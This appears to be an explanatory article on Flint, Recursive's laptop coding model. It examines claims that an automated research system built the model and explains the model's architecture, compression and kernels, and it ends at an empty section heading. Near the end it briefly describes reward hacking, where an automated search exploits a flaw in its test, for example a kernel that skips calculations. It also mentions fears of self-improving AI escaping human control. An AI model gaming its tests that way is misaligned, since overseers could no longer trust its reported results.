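# Flint as evidence in the debate over recursive self-improvement

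## What are Flint and recursive self-improvement?

Flint is an AI model that writes and edits software. The startup Recursive released it on 21 October 2026, and it is small enough to run on a laptop. It is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download the numbers that make it up, and its Apache 2.0 licence lets people use and alter it for free. Much of the interest in Flint came from how Recursive made it. The company said that its automated research system, the Eureka Machine, had a part in nearly every stage of the work. Recursive describes its goal as AI that improves itself, an idea usually called recursive self-improvement, or RSI. The idea is about sixty years older than the company, and people now use the term in several senses. Whether Flint is evidence for RSI depends a good deal on which sense they mean.

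### How a model like Flint works

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Its parameters are the numbers it uses to calculate each new token, and training adjusts them until the output is good. Flint has 40 billion parameters. In an ordinary "dense" model, every parameter is used for every token. Flint is a mixture of experts. Most of its parameters sit in separate blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few experts for each token. 杨 (2026), in *田渊栋创业后首个模型Flint发布*, a report on the Chinese site DoNews, says Flint has 256 of these experts. Six of them work on any one token, alongside one more expert that works on all tokens. Flint's active parameters, the ones it uses for a single token, number about 2.5 billion, a sixteenth of the total.

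This matters on a laptop because the machine has to fetch the active parameters from memory for each token, and the fetching often takes longer than the arithmetic. A mixture of experts reduces the fetching, but the whole model still takes up memory because the next token may use any of the experts.

Quantization reduces the memory a model needs by storing each parameter with fewer bits. At 16 bits each, 40 billion parameters fill about 80 gigabytes, and the Apple machine for which 杨 reports Flint's speed has 48. At 4 bits, they would fill about 20. Fewer bits make the numbers coarser and possibly the model less accurate, so most of the work goes into choosing which parts to compress and then recovering any lost accuracy.

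A kernel is a low-level program that carries out one of a model's calculations on a particular chip. Two kernels can compute the same result at very different speeds, and a kernel written for an Apple chip will not run on an Nvidia one. Companies that want a model to run fast on a given laptop therefore often write their own kernels.

These jobs are part of a longer pipeline, the full set of stages in making a model. Developers collect and filter data, choose an architecture (the model's overall shape, including the number and size of its experts), train the model, compress it, and write the software that runs it on the user's machine. They also need infrastructure, the code that keeps many chips working together during training. Recursive's *Introducing Flint* lists contributions from the Eureka Machine in all of these areas. It describes the machine as a system that proposes ideas, implements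 them, tests them and uses the results to decide what to try next.

### Recursive and its stake in the claim

Richard Socher, who leads Recursive, was formerly chief scientist at the software company Salesforce and founded the AI search engine You.com. In January 2026, while raising money for the new company, he summed up its premise as "AI is code, and AI can code," according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*. AI models are software, and they have become good at writing software, so a model might be able to build a better model.

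The company, whose full name is Recursive Superintelligence, announced itself on 13 May 2026. It had raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion. GV, the venture capital arm of Google's parent Alphabet, led the round with the investment firm Greycroft, and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD took part. The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026) reported that the company had fewer than 30 staff and no product yet. The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* reported that it had no concrete technical results at that point either.

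Investors were paying for the people and the idea. Socher has seven co-founders. Yuandong Tian directed research at Meta's AI laboratory FAIR, Tim Rocktäschel was a principal scientist at Google DeepMind, and Josh Tobin came from OpenAI. Alexey Dosovitskiy co-wrote the 2020 paper that introduced the Vision Transformer, an influential design for image models. The others are Caiming Xiong, Tim Shi and Jeff Clune. Clune's background is the closest to the company's purpose. He and four Recursive employees helped write the paper on the Darwin Gödel Machine, an AI agent that rewrites its own code, according to *Recursive Superintelligence*, an account of the deal by GV, the lead investor.

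According to GV, Recursive's first goal is a system with the capability of "50,000 PhDs", which would work on AI research before moving on to subjects such as medicine, batteries and fusion. The company's launch announcement, as quoted by The Decoder, called AI that recursively improves itself the fastest path to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. On 28 July Recursive signed a multi-year agreement worth $410 million to run its automated research system on Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. In the press release (Amazon, 2026), Socher said that Recursive's advantage "will compound" as its research loops run autonomously. Flint followed in October, and *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI* (Constantin, 2026) identifies it as the company's first model.

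Recursive therefore gains commercially if people believe that its system can build AI. The Next Web noted in May that the large laboratories sell models and access to them, whereas Recursive was betting on the self-improvement loop itself as the product. Flint is free to use, so its value to the company lies largely in what it suggests about the system that built it. Several of the company's partners also have a stake. The Amazon Web Services executive Jason Bennett said in Amazon's release that self-improving AI "creates a compounding demand for compute", which Amazon's cloud business sells. Nvidia, an investor, published a figure for how much the custom code sped up Flint on Nvidia's own hardware. The statements may still be true, but most of the early testimony about Flint comes from parties who benefit from a favourable reading. This matters less for claims about Flint's speed, which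 anyone can test by downloading it, than for claims about how much of the work people did to make it, which can't be checked from the download.

### Recursive self-improvement

The idea of recursive self-improvement goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The argument remained theoretical for decades because it starts from a machine that already surpasses humans at every intellectual activity. The best-known formal treatment, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003), was also theoretical. It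 is a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement.

Later writers kept Good's feedback but dropped his demanding starting point. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) defines improvement as recursive when the means of improvement also improve, so that gains can compound. For example, suppose a laboratory takes 100 days to build a model, then buys an AI tool that halves the time. Every later model takes 50 days, because nothing the laboratory builds changes the tool. In a second laboratory, each finished model helps to build the next one and cuts the time by a tenth, so successive models take 100, 90, 81 and 73 days. Only the second laboratory is improving recursively, although the first is ahead for quite a while.

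The second sequence might level off, with each model saving less time than the one before. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats this as an open question. Self-improvement might fizzle out because evaluation methods cannot keep up, or the resources needed to sustain it might grow sharply. The paper also considers it arguable that weak loops of this kind, with people still involved, are already running. So a person can accept that some recursive improvement exists without expecting Good's explosion.

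*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that recursive improvement can run through a whole research organisation of people, AI agents, automated tests and computers, and does not require a single program that rewrites its own code. A growing role for AI in research demonstrates such a loop only if the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for making further ones. *ReSI* (2026) summarises a related scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which distinguishes systems that merely modify themselves, systems that get better while their method of improvement stays fixed, and systems in which each new version is better at optimising the versions after it. Yampolskiy reserves the word "recursive" for the third kind.

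The industry uses the term less carefully, and its use spread quickly in 2026. *RSI Is the New AGI* describes companies taking it up: OpenAI wrote of "early signs" of RSI in current systems, and the Japanese company Sakana AI opened an RSI Lab. In January, Axios had applied the phrase to something different, models that keep learning after their release. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement more strictly, as an AI system fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor, and adds, "We are not there yet." *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers by Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), uses a different strict criterion. Its "open-ended" form requires a system to change the criteria or machinery of improvement as well as itself, with no fixed outside standard. Nearly all the work surveyed falls short of this because it improves a system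 against a fixed standard.

Anthropic's definition combines how little people do with whether the results feed back into AI research, though the two can vary separately. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models them separately. In its equations, greater AI capability raises the productivity of AI research after some delay, and this feedback can be strong even while people do a substantial part of the work. The plainest definition of recursive self-improvement that keeps the two separate is a process in which an AI improves the system that does the improving, so that each round makes the next one easier or faster.

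Automated AI research is a broader category than recursive self-improvement (RSI). It covers AI systems that propose, code, run and judge experiments on AI, whether or not the results improve those same systems. Recursive's chief executive, Socher, makes a similar distinction. In a talk on 1 July 2026, *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, Socher (2026) said that automated research is usually not RSI. For example, someone can ask such a system to improve a different AI, such as a small chat model that trains in five minutes. Socher said of this, "It's an important milestone, but it's not actual RSI." Socher described true RSI as having access to everything from its training to the software around it, and updating the whole system in its next version.

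### Coverage, share, speed-up and the closed loop

A phrase like "built by AI" can be true in several ways, and four questions help to separate them.

Coverage is the number of pipeline stages to which AI contributed. It is the easiest of the four to report and to score well on, because a small contribution to a stage counts as much as a large one.

Share is how much of the work and decision-making AI did within those stages. AI's share of the work can differ greatly from its share of the decisions. An agent may run a thousand experiments on a question a person chose, using a test a person wrote, and the choice of question may have mattered more than any of the runs. Chen and colleagues identify setting the research direction as the bottleneck that keeps people involved.

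Speed-up is the time the same people would have needed to finish the work without AI, divided by the time they took with it. The first number is usually a guess, because nobody builds the same model both with and without AI. AI can do a large share of the work without producing a large speed-up. If AI does four fifths of a project instantly and people do the remaining fifth at their old pace, the project finishes at most five times faster. Time that people spend checking the AI's work reduces the speed-up further.

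The last question is whether there is a closed loop, meaning that the model produced goes on to improve the system that produced it. A research system consists of one or more models and a harness, the software that gives the models instructions, tools and memory. The new model might replace one of the old ones or write a better harness. Either would close the loop if it made the system better at research. Chen and colleagues use "closed loop" differently, for a system that checks and applies its own improvements without human review. That belongs under share, because a system can improve itself even if people approve every step, and producing models unattended doesn't guarantee that it will get better at producing them.

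A hypothetical company shows how widely the answers can differ. Ten people build a model that identifies birds from recordings of their song, and they rent an AI agent from another firm to help. The agent deletes duplicate recordings from the data, tries twelve architectures from a list that one of the staff wrote, adjusts a few training settings, tests how well the model survives compression to 4 bits, and writes a kernel for a popular phone. The company can truthfully say that AI contributed to all five stages, so coverage is complete. But the agent did only about a tenth of the work, and people made every important decision. The project took 18 weeks instead of 20, a speed-up of about 1.1. The closed loop scores zero because the bird model cannot design experiments and the rented agent is exactly as good at research after the release as it was before.

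A better agent would not change that last answer. Even if it did nine tenths of the work and finished in two weeks, a tenfold speed-up, the bird model would not help with the next project. To close the loop, the company would have to build something its agent could use. If it built a coding model, even with AI help at only one of the five stages, and then used that model in the agent, the model might speed up the next project. Flint is a coding model, so Recursive could at least take that route, and it names this as the plan in its announcement: "building a research process that improves with each model it produces."

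## What did Recursive say AI had done, and how did the press report it?

Recursive's written account of making Flint is more cautious than several of the headlines that followed. In its announcement of 21 October, the company described its Eureka Machine as helping a small team. By 23 October, some headlines called Flint a model "largely built" by AI. Recursive had mostly described how many stages AI contributed to, while the headlines were about how much of the work AI did. The announcement gives no figure for that amount.

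### The company's wording

Recursive's central claim in the announcement is that the Eureka Machine "helped develop nearly every part of Flint's model-building stack". The company says this ranged from data and training recipes to infrastructure and making the finished model run faster, and later adds optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training. "Nearly" implies that the machine didn't help develop at least one part, but Recursive doesn't identify it.

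Recursive credits "our small team of people and agents" with building Flint. Agents are AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks, so Recursive is counting AI as part of the team here. Later, it writes that the machine's discoveries "helped our small team build Flint from scratch", which reads more as if the team built Flint and the machine assisted. Recursive doesn't specify in either sentence, or in the subtitle "Built with automated research", how people and AI divided the work.

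Recursive uses stronger verbs for particular pieces of engineering, saying that the Eureka Machine "explored" arrangements of experts, "searched" for ways to compress the model and "produced" kernels. If those sentences are accurate, AI did much more than assist with these jobs. But all the worked examples come from architecture, compression and kernels, because Recursive chose them to explain why Flint is fast on a laptop. For data, training and infrastructure, the company says only that it "applied the same approach" and combined the resulting discoveries. Recursive therefore gives detailed support for its claim of near-complete coverage at some stages and almost none at others, including the training that gave Flint its coding ability.

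Socher reportedly made a stronger claim to Wired, saying that nearly every aspect of the pipeline was "done and improved upon by AI". He described the same range of stages as the announcement but attributed more of the work in each to AI. Fixing one bug in the data-filtering code, for example, would count as helping with the data but not as doing it. If his remark is accurate and meant literally, AI did most of the work in nearly every stage.

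The words "improved upon by AI" make the phrase harder to interpret. If people wrote the first version of a training recipe and an AI then improved it, the recipe was "improved upon by AI", but only the improvements were "done by AI". Even read literally, the phrase covers only carrying out the work, so people may still have decided what work to do.

The announcement is probably the better guide to what Recursive is willing to defend, because companies usually have time to revise a launch post, while a remark in an interview may be imprecise. Recursive also benefits if people think AI did most of the work, yet it chose the word "helped" for the announcement. That could mean that people did a substantial share, or that nobody at the company had measured the shares and "helped" was the safe choice.

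Socher has described the division of labour differently on other occasions. In the July talk, before Flint came out, he presented the Eureka Machine as a practical research loop that Recursive would next use to improve the machinery of AI research. At a Fortune conference in San Francisco on 7 December, he answered fears that self-improving AI might escape human control by stressing the role of people. "We define the rewards, we define the environments," he said, according to Lichtenberg's *Richard Socher's startup is teaching AI to build itself* (2026). A reward is the score an AI system learns to raise, and an environment is the setting in which it works and receives that score.

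The December remark was about Recursive's self-improvement work in general and doesn't establish who set the targets for Flint. It is compatible with the Wired remark, since an AI can do nearly all of the work within limits set by people. Recursive also had reason to emphasize its research system when launching a model built with it, and to emphasize its staff when its chief executive faced questions about runaway AI.

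### How the headlines changed the claim

On 21 October, the day of the release, TechCrunch called Flint a laptop coding model that Recursive "says was largely built by AI". This attributes the claim to the company, but "largely" describes how much of the work AI did, and Recursive doesn't use the word in its account of the build. Socher's reported remark to Wired would justify it better than the announcement does.

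Two days later, The Next Web stated the company's claim as fact in the headline of Constantin's article, "Recursive releases Flint, a laptop coding model largely built by its own AI". In the opening paragraph, Constantin attributes to Recursive the claim that the system "helped build nearly every part of it", then mentions the small team of people and agents. The Next Web used still weaker wording in the short description it supplied for search engines and social media, calling Flint a model "its own AI helped build".

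Constantin's paraphrase also makes a smaller change. Recursive wrote that the machine helped with nearly every part of the model-building *stack*, meaning the methods and software behind the model. In the article, this becomes nearly every part of Flint. The software that keeps training chips running, for example, is part of the stack but not part of the model people download.

Other outlets stayed close to the cautious version or barely mentioned AI's role. The headline of Webrazzi's *Recursive, yapay zeka desteğiyle geliştirdiği kodlama modeli Flint'i tanıttı* (2026), published in Turkish on 22 October, says that Recursive developed the model "with AI support". Smith (2026), writing for people who build and run software at DevOps.com, focused the headline of *Recursive Flint Puts a Fast Agentic Coding Model on Developers’ Laptops* on where Flint runs and left out AI's role. The summary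 briefly mentions that Flint was "built with help from" the Eureka Machine, alongside privacy and the absence of usage fees.

TechCrunch's "largely" came first, Webrazzi's mild headline came a day later, and Smith's article followed on 26 October, so the claim didn't simply grow as it passed from one outlet to the next. An outlet's wording seems to have depended more on whether it was covering a new coding tool or a step towards self-improving AI.

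The Russian technology site 3DNews reportedly described Flint as full recursive self-improvement. Even if AI had done all the work on Flint, that would not establish the closed loop this description implies. Recursive claims less in its announcement, where it describes self-improving AI as its goal and Flint as its "starting point".

One Chinese headline could be read as saying that a self-improving AI trained Flint. The title of 杨's report for DoNews translates roughly as "Tian Yuandong's first model since founding a company, Flint, released: RSI trained from scratch, completed in four months". "RSI" can stand for recursive self-improvement, but here it may just mean the company, whose full name is Recursive Superintelligence and which publishes its models under the account name RecursiveSI. The article fits that reading better, since it covers Flint's design, speed and test scores and never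 mentions the Eureka Machine.

Fortune's December headline, that Socher's startup "is teaching AI to build itself", describes the company's goal. Lichtenberg likewise describes self-improvement as Recursive's business and says the company is trying to get AI to do the work of AI researchers. Neither description is a claim about how much of Flint was built by AI, although a reader who already knows about Flint might take it as one.

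### Comparing the claims by coverage and share

Saying that AI helped with "nearly every part" of building a model is different from saying that the model was "largely" built by AI, and either claim can be true without the other. If the project has ten stages of equal size and AI does 5% of the work in nine of them, it has helped with nearly every part but done only 4.5% of the whole. If it does 95% of the work in the same nine, it has still helped with nearly every part, but it has done 85.5% of the whole. If the stages are unequal and writing kernels takes 60% of the labour, an AI that does 90% of the kernel work and nothing else has done 54% of the project. "Largely built by AI" would then be defensible even though AI contributed to only one of the ten stages.

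The table sets the main wordings in order, with the most cautious first.

| Wording | Source | Coverage | Smallest share it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Built with help from" the Eureka Machine | Smith, summary | Not stated | Anything above zero |
| Developed "with AI support" | Webrazzi, headline | Not stated | Anything above zero |
| "Helped develop nearly every part" of the stack | Recursive, announcement | Nearly complete | A little in nearly every stage |
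| "It says was largely built by AI" | TechCrunch, headline | Not stated | More than half, on Recursive's word |
| "Largely built by its own AI" | Constantin, headline | Not stated | More than half, as fact |
| "Done and improved upon by AI" | Socher, reportedly to Wired | Nearly complete | Most of the work in nearly every stage |

The phrase "AI builds AI" would go near the top of this table, although it sounds as if it belongs lower. Turing Post, a newsletter about AI, defines it as using AI models to help develop or operate AI systems, and notes that the AI's degree of independence varies. Flint meets that definition if the announcement is true at all. So does any model whose developers used an AI assistant to write some of the training code.

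### What Recursive's account leaves out

"Helped" could describe a wide range of contributions by AI. The announcement's explanation of how Recursive built the model omits the few facts that would show where Flint falls in that range.

- It gives no percentage for AI's share of the work. A percentage would also need a unit, since AI's share of the experiments could be much larger than its share of the decisions.

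- It doesn't estimate the time saved. "Under four months" is only how long the project took with the Eureka Machine.

- It doesn't give the size of the "small team". Eight people working for four months put in 32 person-months, and 25 people put in 100, so the phrase covers quite different amounts of human labour. The Next Web's report in May that the company had fewer than 30 staff is only a loose guide, because Recursive may have hired more people since and not all of them need have worked on Flint.

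- It doesn't state the computing power used, either to train Flint or to run the machine's experiments. The second figure matters because an automated system can make up for weak judgement by trying a very large number of options. Recursive's $410 million agreement with Amazon covers several years of automated research and doesn't isolate the cost of this project.

- It doesn't name the AI models that power the Eureka Machine. Flint is Recursive's first model, so the machine presumably relied on models from other companies, unless Recursive had unreleased ones of its own. In the first case, The Next Web's phrase "its own AI" would be accurate for the research system and misleading about the models doing the reasoning inside it.

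- It doesn't report how many of the machine's proposals failed, or how often staff rejected or corrected them. An account made up of successes can't distinguish a system that was usually right from one whose rare good ideas people picked out.

The largest gap in Recursive's account is who chose to build a coding model for laptops, who picked what the company calls "our target benchmarks" and who decided that the result was good enough to release. The announcement has one small clue. On architecture, Recursive writes "We started by searching" for a design that would run faster on local hardware, and only then describes the Eureka Machine exploring the options. That suggests people set the objective and the machine searched within it, which would fit Socher's December remark about rewards and environments. But "we" may include the agents, given how Recursive describes its team, and the company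 doesn't explain who chose the starting design or who approved the final one.

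## What did the Eureka Machine do to build Flint?

Recursive describes three parts of the Eureka Machine's work in enough detail to follow: the search for Flint's architecture, the recipe for compressing the model, and the kernels that run it on Apple and Nvidia chips. All three made Flint faster on a laptop. They also suit an automated system, because a program can score each attempt and try another.

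### The research loop

The Eureka Machine repeatedly proposes a change, implements it, tests it and chooses the next step. In an architecture search, for example, it might propose replacing 128 large experts with 256 smaller ones. The system would write that change into the training code, train a small model, and measure its speed and its score on coding problems. If the result was good, it might try even smaller experts; otherwise it might go back to 128 and change something else.

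According to Recursive, the system follows several directions in parallel, builds on earlier experiments and combines promising ideas. Combinations need their own tests because improvements often overlap. If one change makes a calculation twice as fast and another removes the need for it, using both is no better than using the second alone.

Automatic tuning software has existed for years, but it usually picks a model's settings from options that a person has listed. The Eureka Machine can go beyond such a list because it proposes ideas and writes code. The three tasks needed this ability to different degrees. Trying different numbers of experts is close to ordinary tuning, while writing a fast kernel takes real programming. Recursive had already used the system to set records on three research benchmarks by June 2026, according to Machine Heart's *Recursive AI Takes Its First Step*, and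 it treated Flint as a practical test on a whole model.

### The architecture search

Recursive wanted an architecture that would generate tokens faster on local hardware by activating fewer parameters for each one. The Eureka Machine started from a baseline with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and tried different widths and arrangements of experts, including how many there are, how big they are and how many work on each token. Width is the length of the list of numbers that represents a token as it passes through the model. A wider model can carry more information about each token, but its matrices are larger and take longer to read from memory.

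The search ended at 40 billion parameters with 2.5 billion active, which is 14% more in total than the baseline and 17% fewer active. Storing more parameters can let a model learn more, while activating fewer reduces the computation for each token. At 4 bits per parameter, the new design takes up about 2.5 gigabytes more than the baseline but reads a quarter of a gigabyte less for each token, a sensible trade on a laptop with memory to spare. Recursive was presumably betting that the extra stored parameters would make up for the reduced computation.

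Recursive says the chosen design "was projected" to offer the best combination of speed and coding performance among those the machine tested. This wording suggests that the machine didn't train every candidate at full size, which would have been extremely expensive. Developers usually train small versions, or train briefly, and extrapolate. They can measure speed directly, since a model with random parameters runs about as fast as a trained one, but they have to predict coding ability. The ranking of designs can change with scale, and Recursive doesn't report training the 35-billion-parameter baseline for comparison, so the search's benefit is fairly clear for speed but unknown for coding.

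Recursive doesn't name the baseline either. The baseline's size matches Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a popular open-weight model with 35 billion total parameters and 3 billion active. Users have tested that model on several Nvidia machines, as in *Benchmark Report*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum. Qwen would be a natural starting point for a local model, but the matching size is the only evidence that Recursive used it. Recursive says it built Flint from scratch, so even if it did start from Qwen, it would have borrowed only the design.

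### How memory limits Flint's speed

The chip has to read Flint's active parameters from memory again for every token because they don't fit in the small, fast memory on the chip itself. This sets a simple upper limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read its memory. Apple's M4 Pro has a bandwidth of 273 gigabytes per second, the same figure Nvidia gives for its small desktop computer, the DGX Spark. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, 2.5 billion parameters take up 5 gigabytes, so an M4 Pro can generate at most about 55 tokens per second. At 4 bits each, they take up 1.25 gigabytes, and the limit rises to about 218.

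By the same calculation, the architecture search could have increased speed by at most 20%, from 182 to 218 tokens per second. The 182 is the limit for the baseline, whose 3 billion active parameters would take up 1.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. Compression matters far more, since storing the same parameters at 4 bits instead of 16 quadruples the limit.

A dense model of similar total size is much slower. With 30 billion parameters at 4 bits, it reads 15 gigabytes for every token and can't exceed 18 tokens per second on this chip. Any good mixture of experts, including the baseline that Recursive started from, would have most of this speed advantage over dense models.

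### Compressing the output layer

Recursive credits the Eureka Machine with an unusual choice in the compression recipe, which was to store the output layer at 4 bits. This layer is the last step of the model. It turns the model's final list of numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses those scores to pick the next token. Because any token could come next, the chip has to read the entire layer each time.

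The output layer's size is the vocabulary multiplied by the width. Local Model Watch's *「Flint-v1.1-GGUF」コーディングエージェント向けMoEモデル* (2026) summarises the model card, or specification sheet, for Flint 1.1, an updated version with the same number of parameters and experts. It lists a vocabulary of 150,144 tokens and about 2.5 billion active parameters with the output layer, or 2.2 billion without it. It doesn't list the width, but dividing the difference of 0.3 billion by 150,144 gives roughly 2,000. Designers tend to choose multiples of large powers of two, so the true width is probably 2,048, which would give the output layer about 307 million parameters.

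The output layer holds less than 1% of the parameters Flint stores but about 12% of those it reads for each token. If it stayed at 16 bits while everything else were reduced to 4, it would account for 36% of the bytes read. The table gives the maximum speed of four versions of Flint on an M4 Pro, assuming a width of 2,048. At that width, the attention layers, which let the model use earlier tokens, have about 0.9 billion parameters.

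| Parts stored at 4 bits, with the rest at 16 | Gigabytes read per token | Most tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 55 |
| Experts and the two dense layers | 3.1 | 88 |
| Everything except the output layer | 1.7 | 160 |
| Everything | 1.25 | 218 |

Compressing Flint's output layer therefore raises the limit by 37%, from 160 to 218, by cutting the bytes read per token by 27%. The gain would be much smaller in a dense model. In one with 30 billion parameters, the same vocabulary and a width of 5,120, the output layer would have about 770 million parameters, and compressing it from 16 bits to 4 would cut the bytes read per token by about 7%.

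This helps to explain why Recursive describes the choice as going against common practice. Other developers often compress the experts and leave the rest alone. Xiaomi does this with one of its MiMo models, according to a model page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Hugging Face's *Ling 3.0 flash MXFP4* describes a similar recipe for a model that is about 95% experts. It keeps everything sensitive to quality at 16 bits and shrank the file from 255 gigabytes to 77.6. Compressing the output layer too saves little extra memory and risks errors in the scores that decide each token, but it is worth trying for someone who wants speed from a model with very few active parameters.

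The idea isn't hard to find. An engineer who listed the bytes Flint reads per token would see the output layer near the top, and an automated search that rewarded speed would probably find the idea too. Keeping the model accurate afterwards was harder.

### Recovering the lost accuracy

A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. Formats such as NVFP4, the Nvidia format that Recursive used, represent a wider range of parameters by multiplying these values by a scale shared across each small group. Suppose the scale is 0.008 and the permitted multiples include 4 and 6 but not 5. A parameter of 0.033 is stored as 4 × 0.008, or 0.032, which is close. A parameter of 0.040 has to be stored as 0.032 or 0.048, and either is off by a fifth. Errors like this across billions of parameters can change which token the model picks.

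One common remedy is quantization-aware training, which simulates the rounding during training so that the model learns to work with coarse numbers. Recursive used this as its baseline. The Eureka Machine then added a stage of distillation, in which the 4-bit version of Flint learned to imitate the 16-bit version.

The student wrote responses to a set of prompts, then trained on them with the teacher as a guide. In the usual form of distillation, both models give a probability for every possible next token at each point in the text, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. If the teacher gives "return" a 70% chance and the student gives it 50%, training raises the student's figure. This provides more information than a single correct answer, because the student also learns which alternatives were nearly as good.

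Training the student on its own writing also gives it practice in continuing after a mistake. A compressed model can make a small mistake early on and then have to continue from text that the teacher would never have produced. Generating responses is slow, so the Eureka Machine's recipe used ones that the student had written in advance. It also used what Recursive calls a "self-discovered" coreset, a small set of examples meant to replace a much larger set. The company doesn't explain how the machine selected the examples.

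The Eureka Machine's contribution was to add an established technique, distilling the compressed model from its full-precision original, and work out the details. Recursive says the result needed nearly half as many training steps as its baseline. The saving in computing power may be smaller, because the compressed model has to generate each response and the original has to process it.

The final 4-bit model scored within 0.7 points of the 16-bit one across Recursive's benchmarks. Later results suggest that the loss can be larger in everyday use. Local Model Watch reports a test from the Flint 1.1 card, with 200 coding tasks run in each of six setups using tools such as Claude Code and Cline. The original Flint solved 81.6% of the tasks at 16 bits and 78.2% in a simulation of 4-bit storage, a loss of 3.4 points. Flint 1.1 lost 1.2 points. Each task ran only once per setup, so some of the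 difference may be chance, and the simulated version may not have gone through the same distillation as the final 4-bit model. Still, the search was for a recipe that preserved Flint's scores on particular benchmarks, and it could easily preserve other abilities less well.

Compression also saved memory. According to Constantin, Socher said the low-bit work shrank Flint by 71%. That would take the model from about 80 gigabytes to 23, or an average of 4.6 bits per parameter. The average is above 4 because the shared scales take up space and some parts may have stayed at higher precision.

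### Writing the kernels

The Eureka Machine next worked on the programs that run the compressed model. Recursive says it produced specialised kernels for multiplying low-bit numbers, running the experts, calculating attention and processing the user's prompt. Prompt processing needs separate kernels because the model can handle many prompt tokens together, using one reading of the parameters for all of them. Its speed is therefore usually limited by how fast the chip calculates, whereas writing the answer one token at a time is usually limited by how fast the chip reads the parameters.

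On Apple's M4 and M5 chips, the machine combined everything needed to generate one token into a single "megakernel", written for Metal, Apple's system for programming graphics chips. Ordinarily a model runs many small kernels in sequence, and the chip loses a little time between them. If each of Flint's 49 layers needed ten kernels and each kernel lost four microseconds, the chip would lose about two milliseconds per token, a serious delay when reading 1.25 gigabytes takes only 4.6 milliseconds. A megakernel avoids most of this delay. It can also keep intermediate results on the chip instead of writing them to memory, and start loading the next parameters before it finishes with the current ones.

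According to Constantin, Nvidia found that the custom kernels sped up Flint on its RTX Spark machines by 55% without any change to the model. A 55% increase in tokens per second means each token takes about 35% less time. This is the most useful figure for the kernels because it separates their effect from that of the architecture and the compression. Nvidia is separate from Recursive but has invested in it. How impressive the speedup is depends on the code Nvidia used for comparison, because almost any kernel would show a large gain over slow code.

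The speed gains also reinforce each other, as Recursive claims. Suppose a token takes ten milliseconds, with half spent reading parameters and half lost to delays between kernels. Cutting the reading by a fifth saves one millisecond, or 10%. If better kernels first eliminate the delays, the same cut saves one millisecond out of five, or 20%. This compounding happens within a single model, so it doesn't amount to recursive self-improvement.

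### Why Flint runs below its speed limit

Recursive reports more than 125 tokens per second on an M4 Pro, and 杨 gives the exact figure as 131.22. That is 60% of the simple calculation's maximum of 218. Each token takes 7.6 milliseconds, while reading the parameters should take 4.6.

Part of the difference comes from the file format. At the average of 4.6 bits implied by Socher's figure, the active parameters take up 1.45 gigabytes rather than 1.25. The real number could be higher still, because the parts that developers keep at higher precision are often read for every token.

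The chip also has to read the model's record of the conversation, a set of numbers that every attention layer stores for each earlier token. According to Local Model Watch, only 14 of Flint's 49 layers use the whole text, and the other 35 use just the latest 513 tokens. If Flint stores these numbers at 16 bits, each earlier token adds about 29 kilobytes of reading in the 14 long-range layers. A conversation of 4,000 tokens adds about 0.15 gigabytes across all 49 layers.

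That makes 1.6 gigabytes per token. Chips rarely sustain their full rated bandwidth, and doing so is harder with a mixture of experts because the parameters it uses are scattered through memory. If the M4 Pro managed 80% of its rating, Flint would generate about 136 tokens per second, close to the reported 131. The 80% and the 4,000 tokens are assumptions, but the calculation shows that Recursive's figure is believable. It also suggests that better kernels alone couldn't make Flint much faster on this chip.

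When a conversation reaches 128,000 tokens, its record takes up almost 3.8 gigabytes, three times as much as the parameters at 4 bits, and the limit drops to about 54 tokens per second. This matters because Recursive gives its headline speeds "at short contexts", while coding agents often work with long ones, since they read many files and keep a history of what they have tried.

Qwen3.6-35B, which matches the baseline in size, runs at 81 tokens per second on a DGX Spark in the same 4-bit format, according to noze's *Local inference on DGX Spark*. That is 45% of its bandwidth limit of 182, so Flint on an M4 Pro seems to use a larger share of its available bandwidth. The comparison is rough because the machines, software and perhaps text lengths were different.

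HardverFokusz.hu's *NVIDIA* (2026) reports that Nvidia presented Flint at its GTC conference in Berlin as capable of a higher speed, 220 tokens per second, without saying on which machine. This is slightly above the limit for a memory bandwidth of 273 gigabytes per second. Nvidia may have used a chip with faster memory, or it may have used speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens and the large one checks them all together, so that one reading of the parameters can produce several tokens.

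### Why these tasks suited an automated system

All three tasks had a fixed goal, a score that a program could calculate, and many possible solutions to try. Kernels are the clearest case. The goal is to compute the same result in less time, and a program can check both by comparing the output with that of a slow, trusted version and timing the run. A trial may take only seconds, so a system can try thousands of bad ideas for each good one.

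Trials of a compression recipe take longer because they involve some training and a set of benchmarks. But the target is equally clear, since the 16-bit model already exists and the compressed one only has to match it. Architecture is the hardest of the three to score because the system has to estimate coding ability from smaller experiments, though it can measure speed immediately.

In these conditions, a system doesn't need especially good judgement to be useful. If one idea in 200 works and each trial takes a minute, the system will find a working idea about every three hours. A human engineer with better ideas but less patience might do worse. So the results are good evidence that the Eureka Machine can search effectively when someone gives it a suitable score, and weaker evidence that it can decide which problems are worth working on.

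The approach also depends heavily on the quality of the score. A system can raise its score by exploiting a flaw in the test, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a kernel might be fast because it skips a calculation that the test inputs never require. Recursive's announcement doesn't describe any checks against this. Flint works on other people's computers, though, which rules out the crudest failures in the finished kernels.

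### The work on data and training

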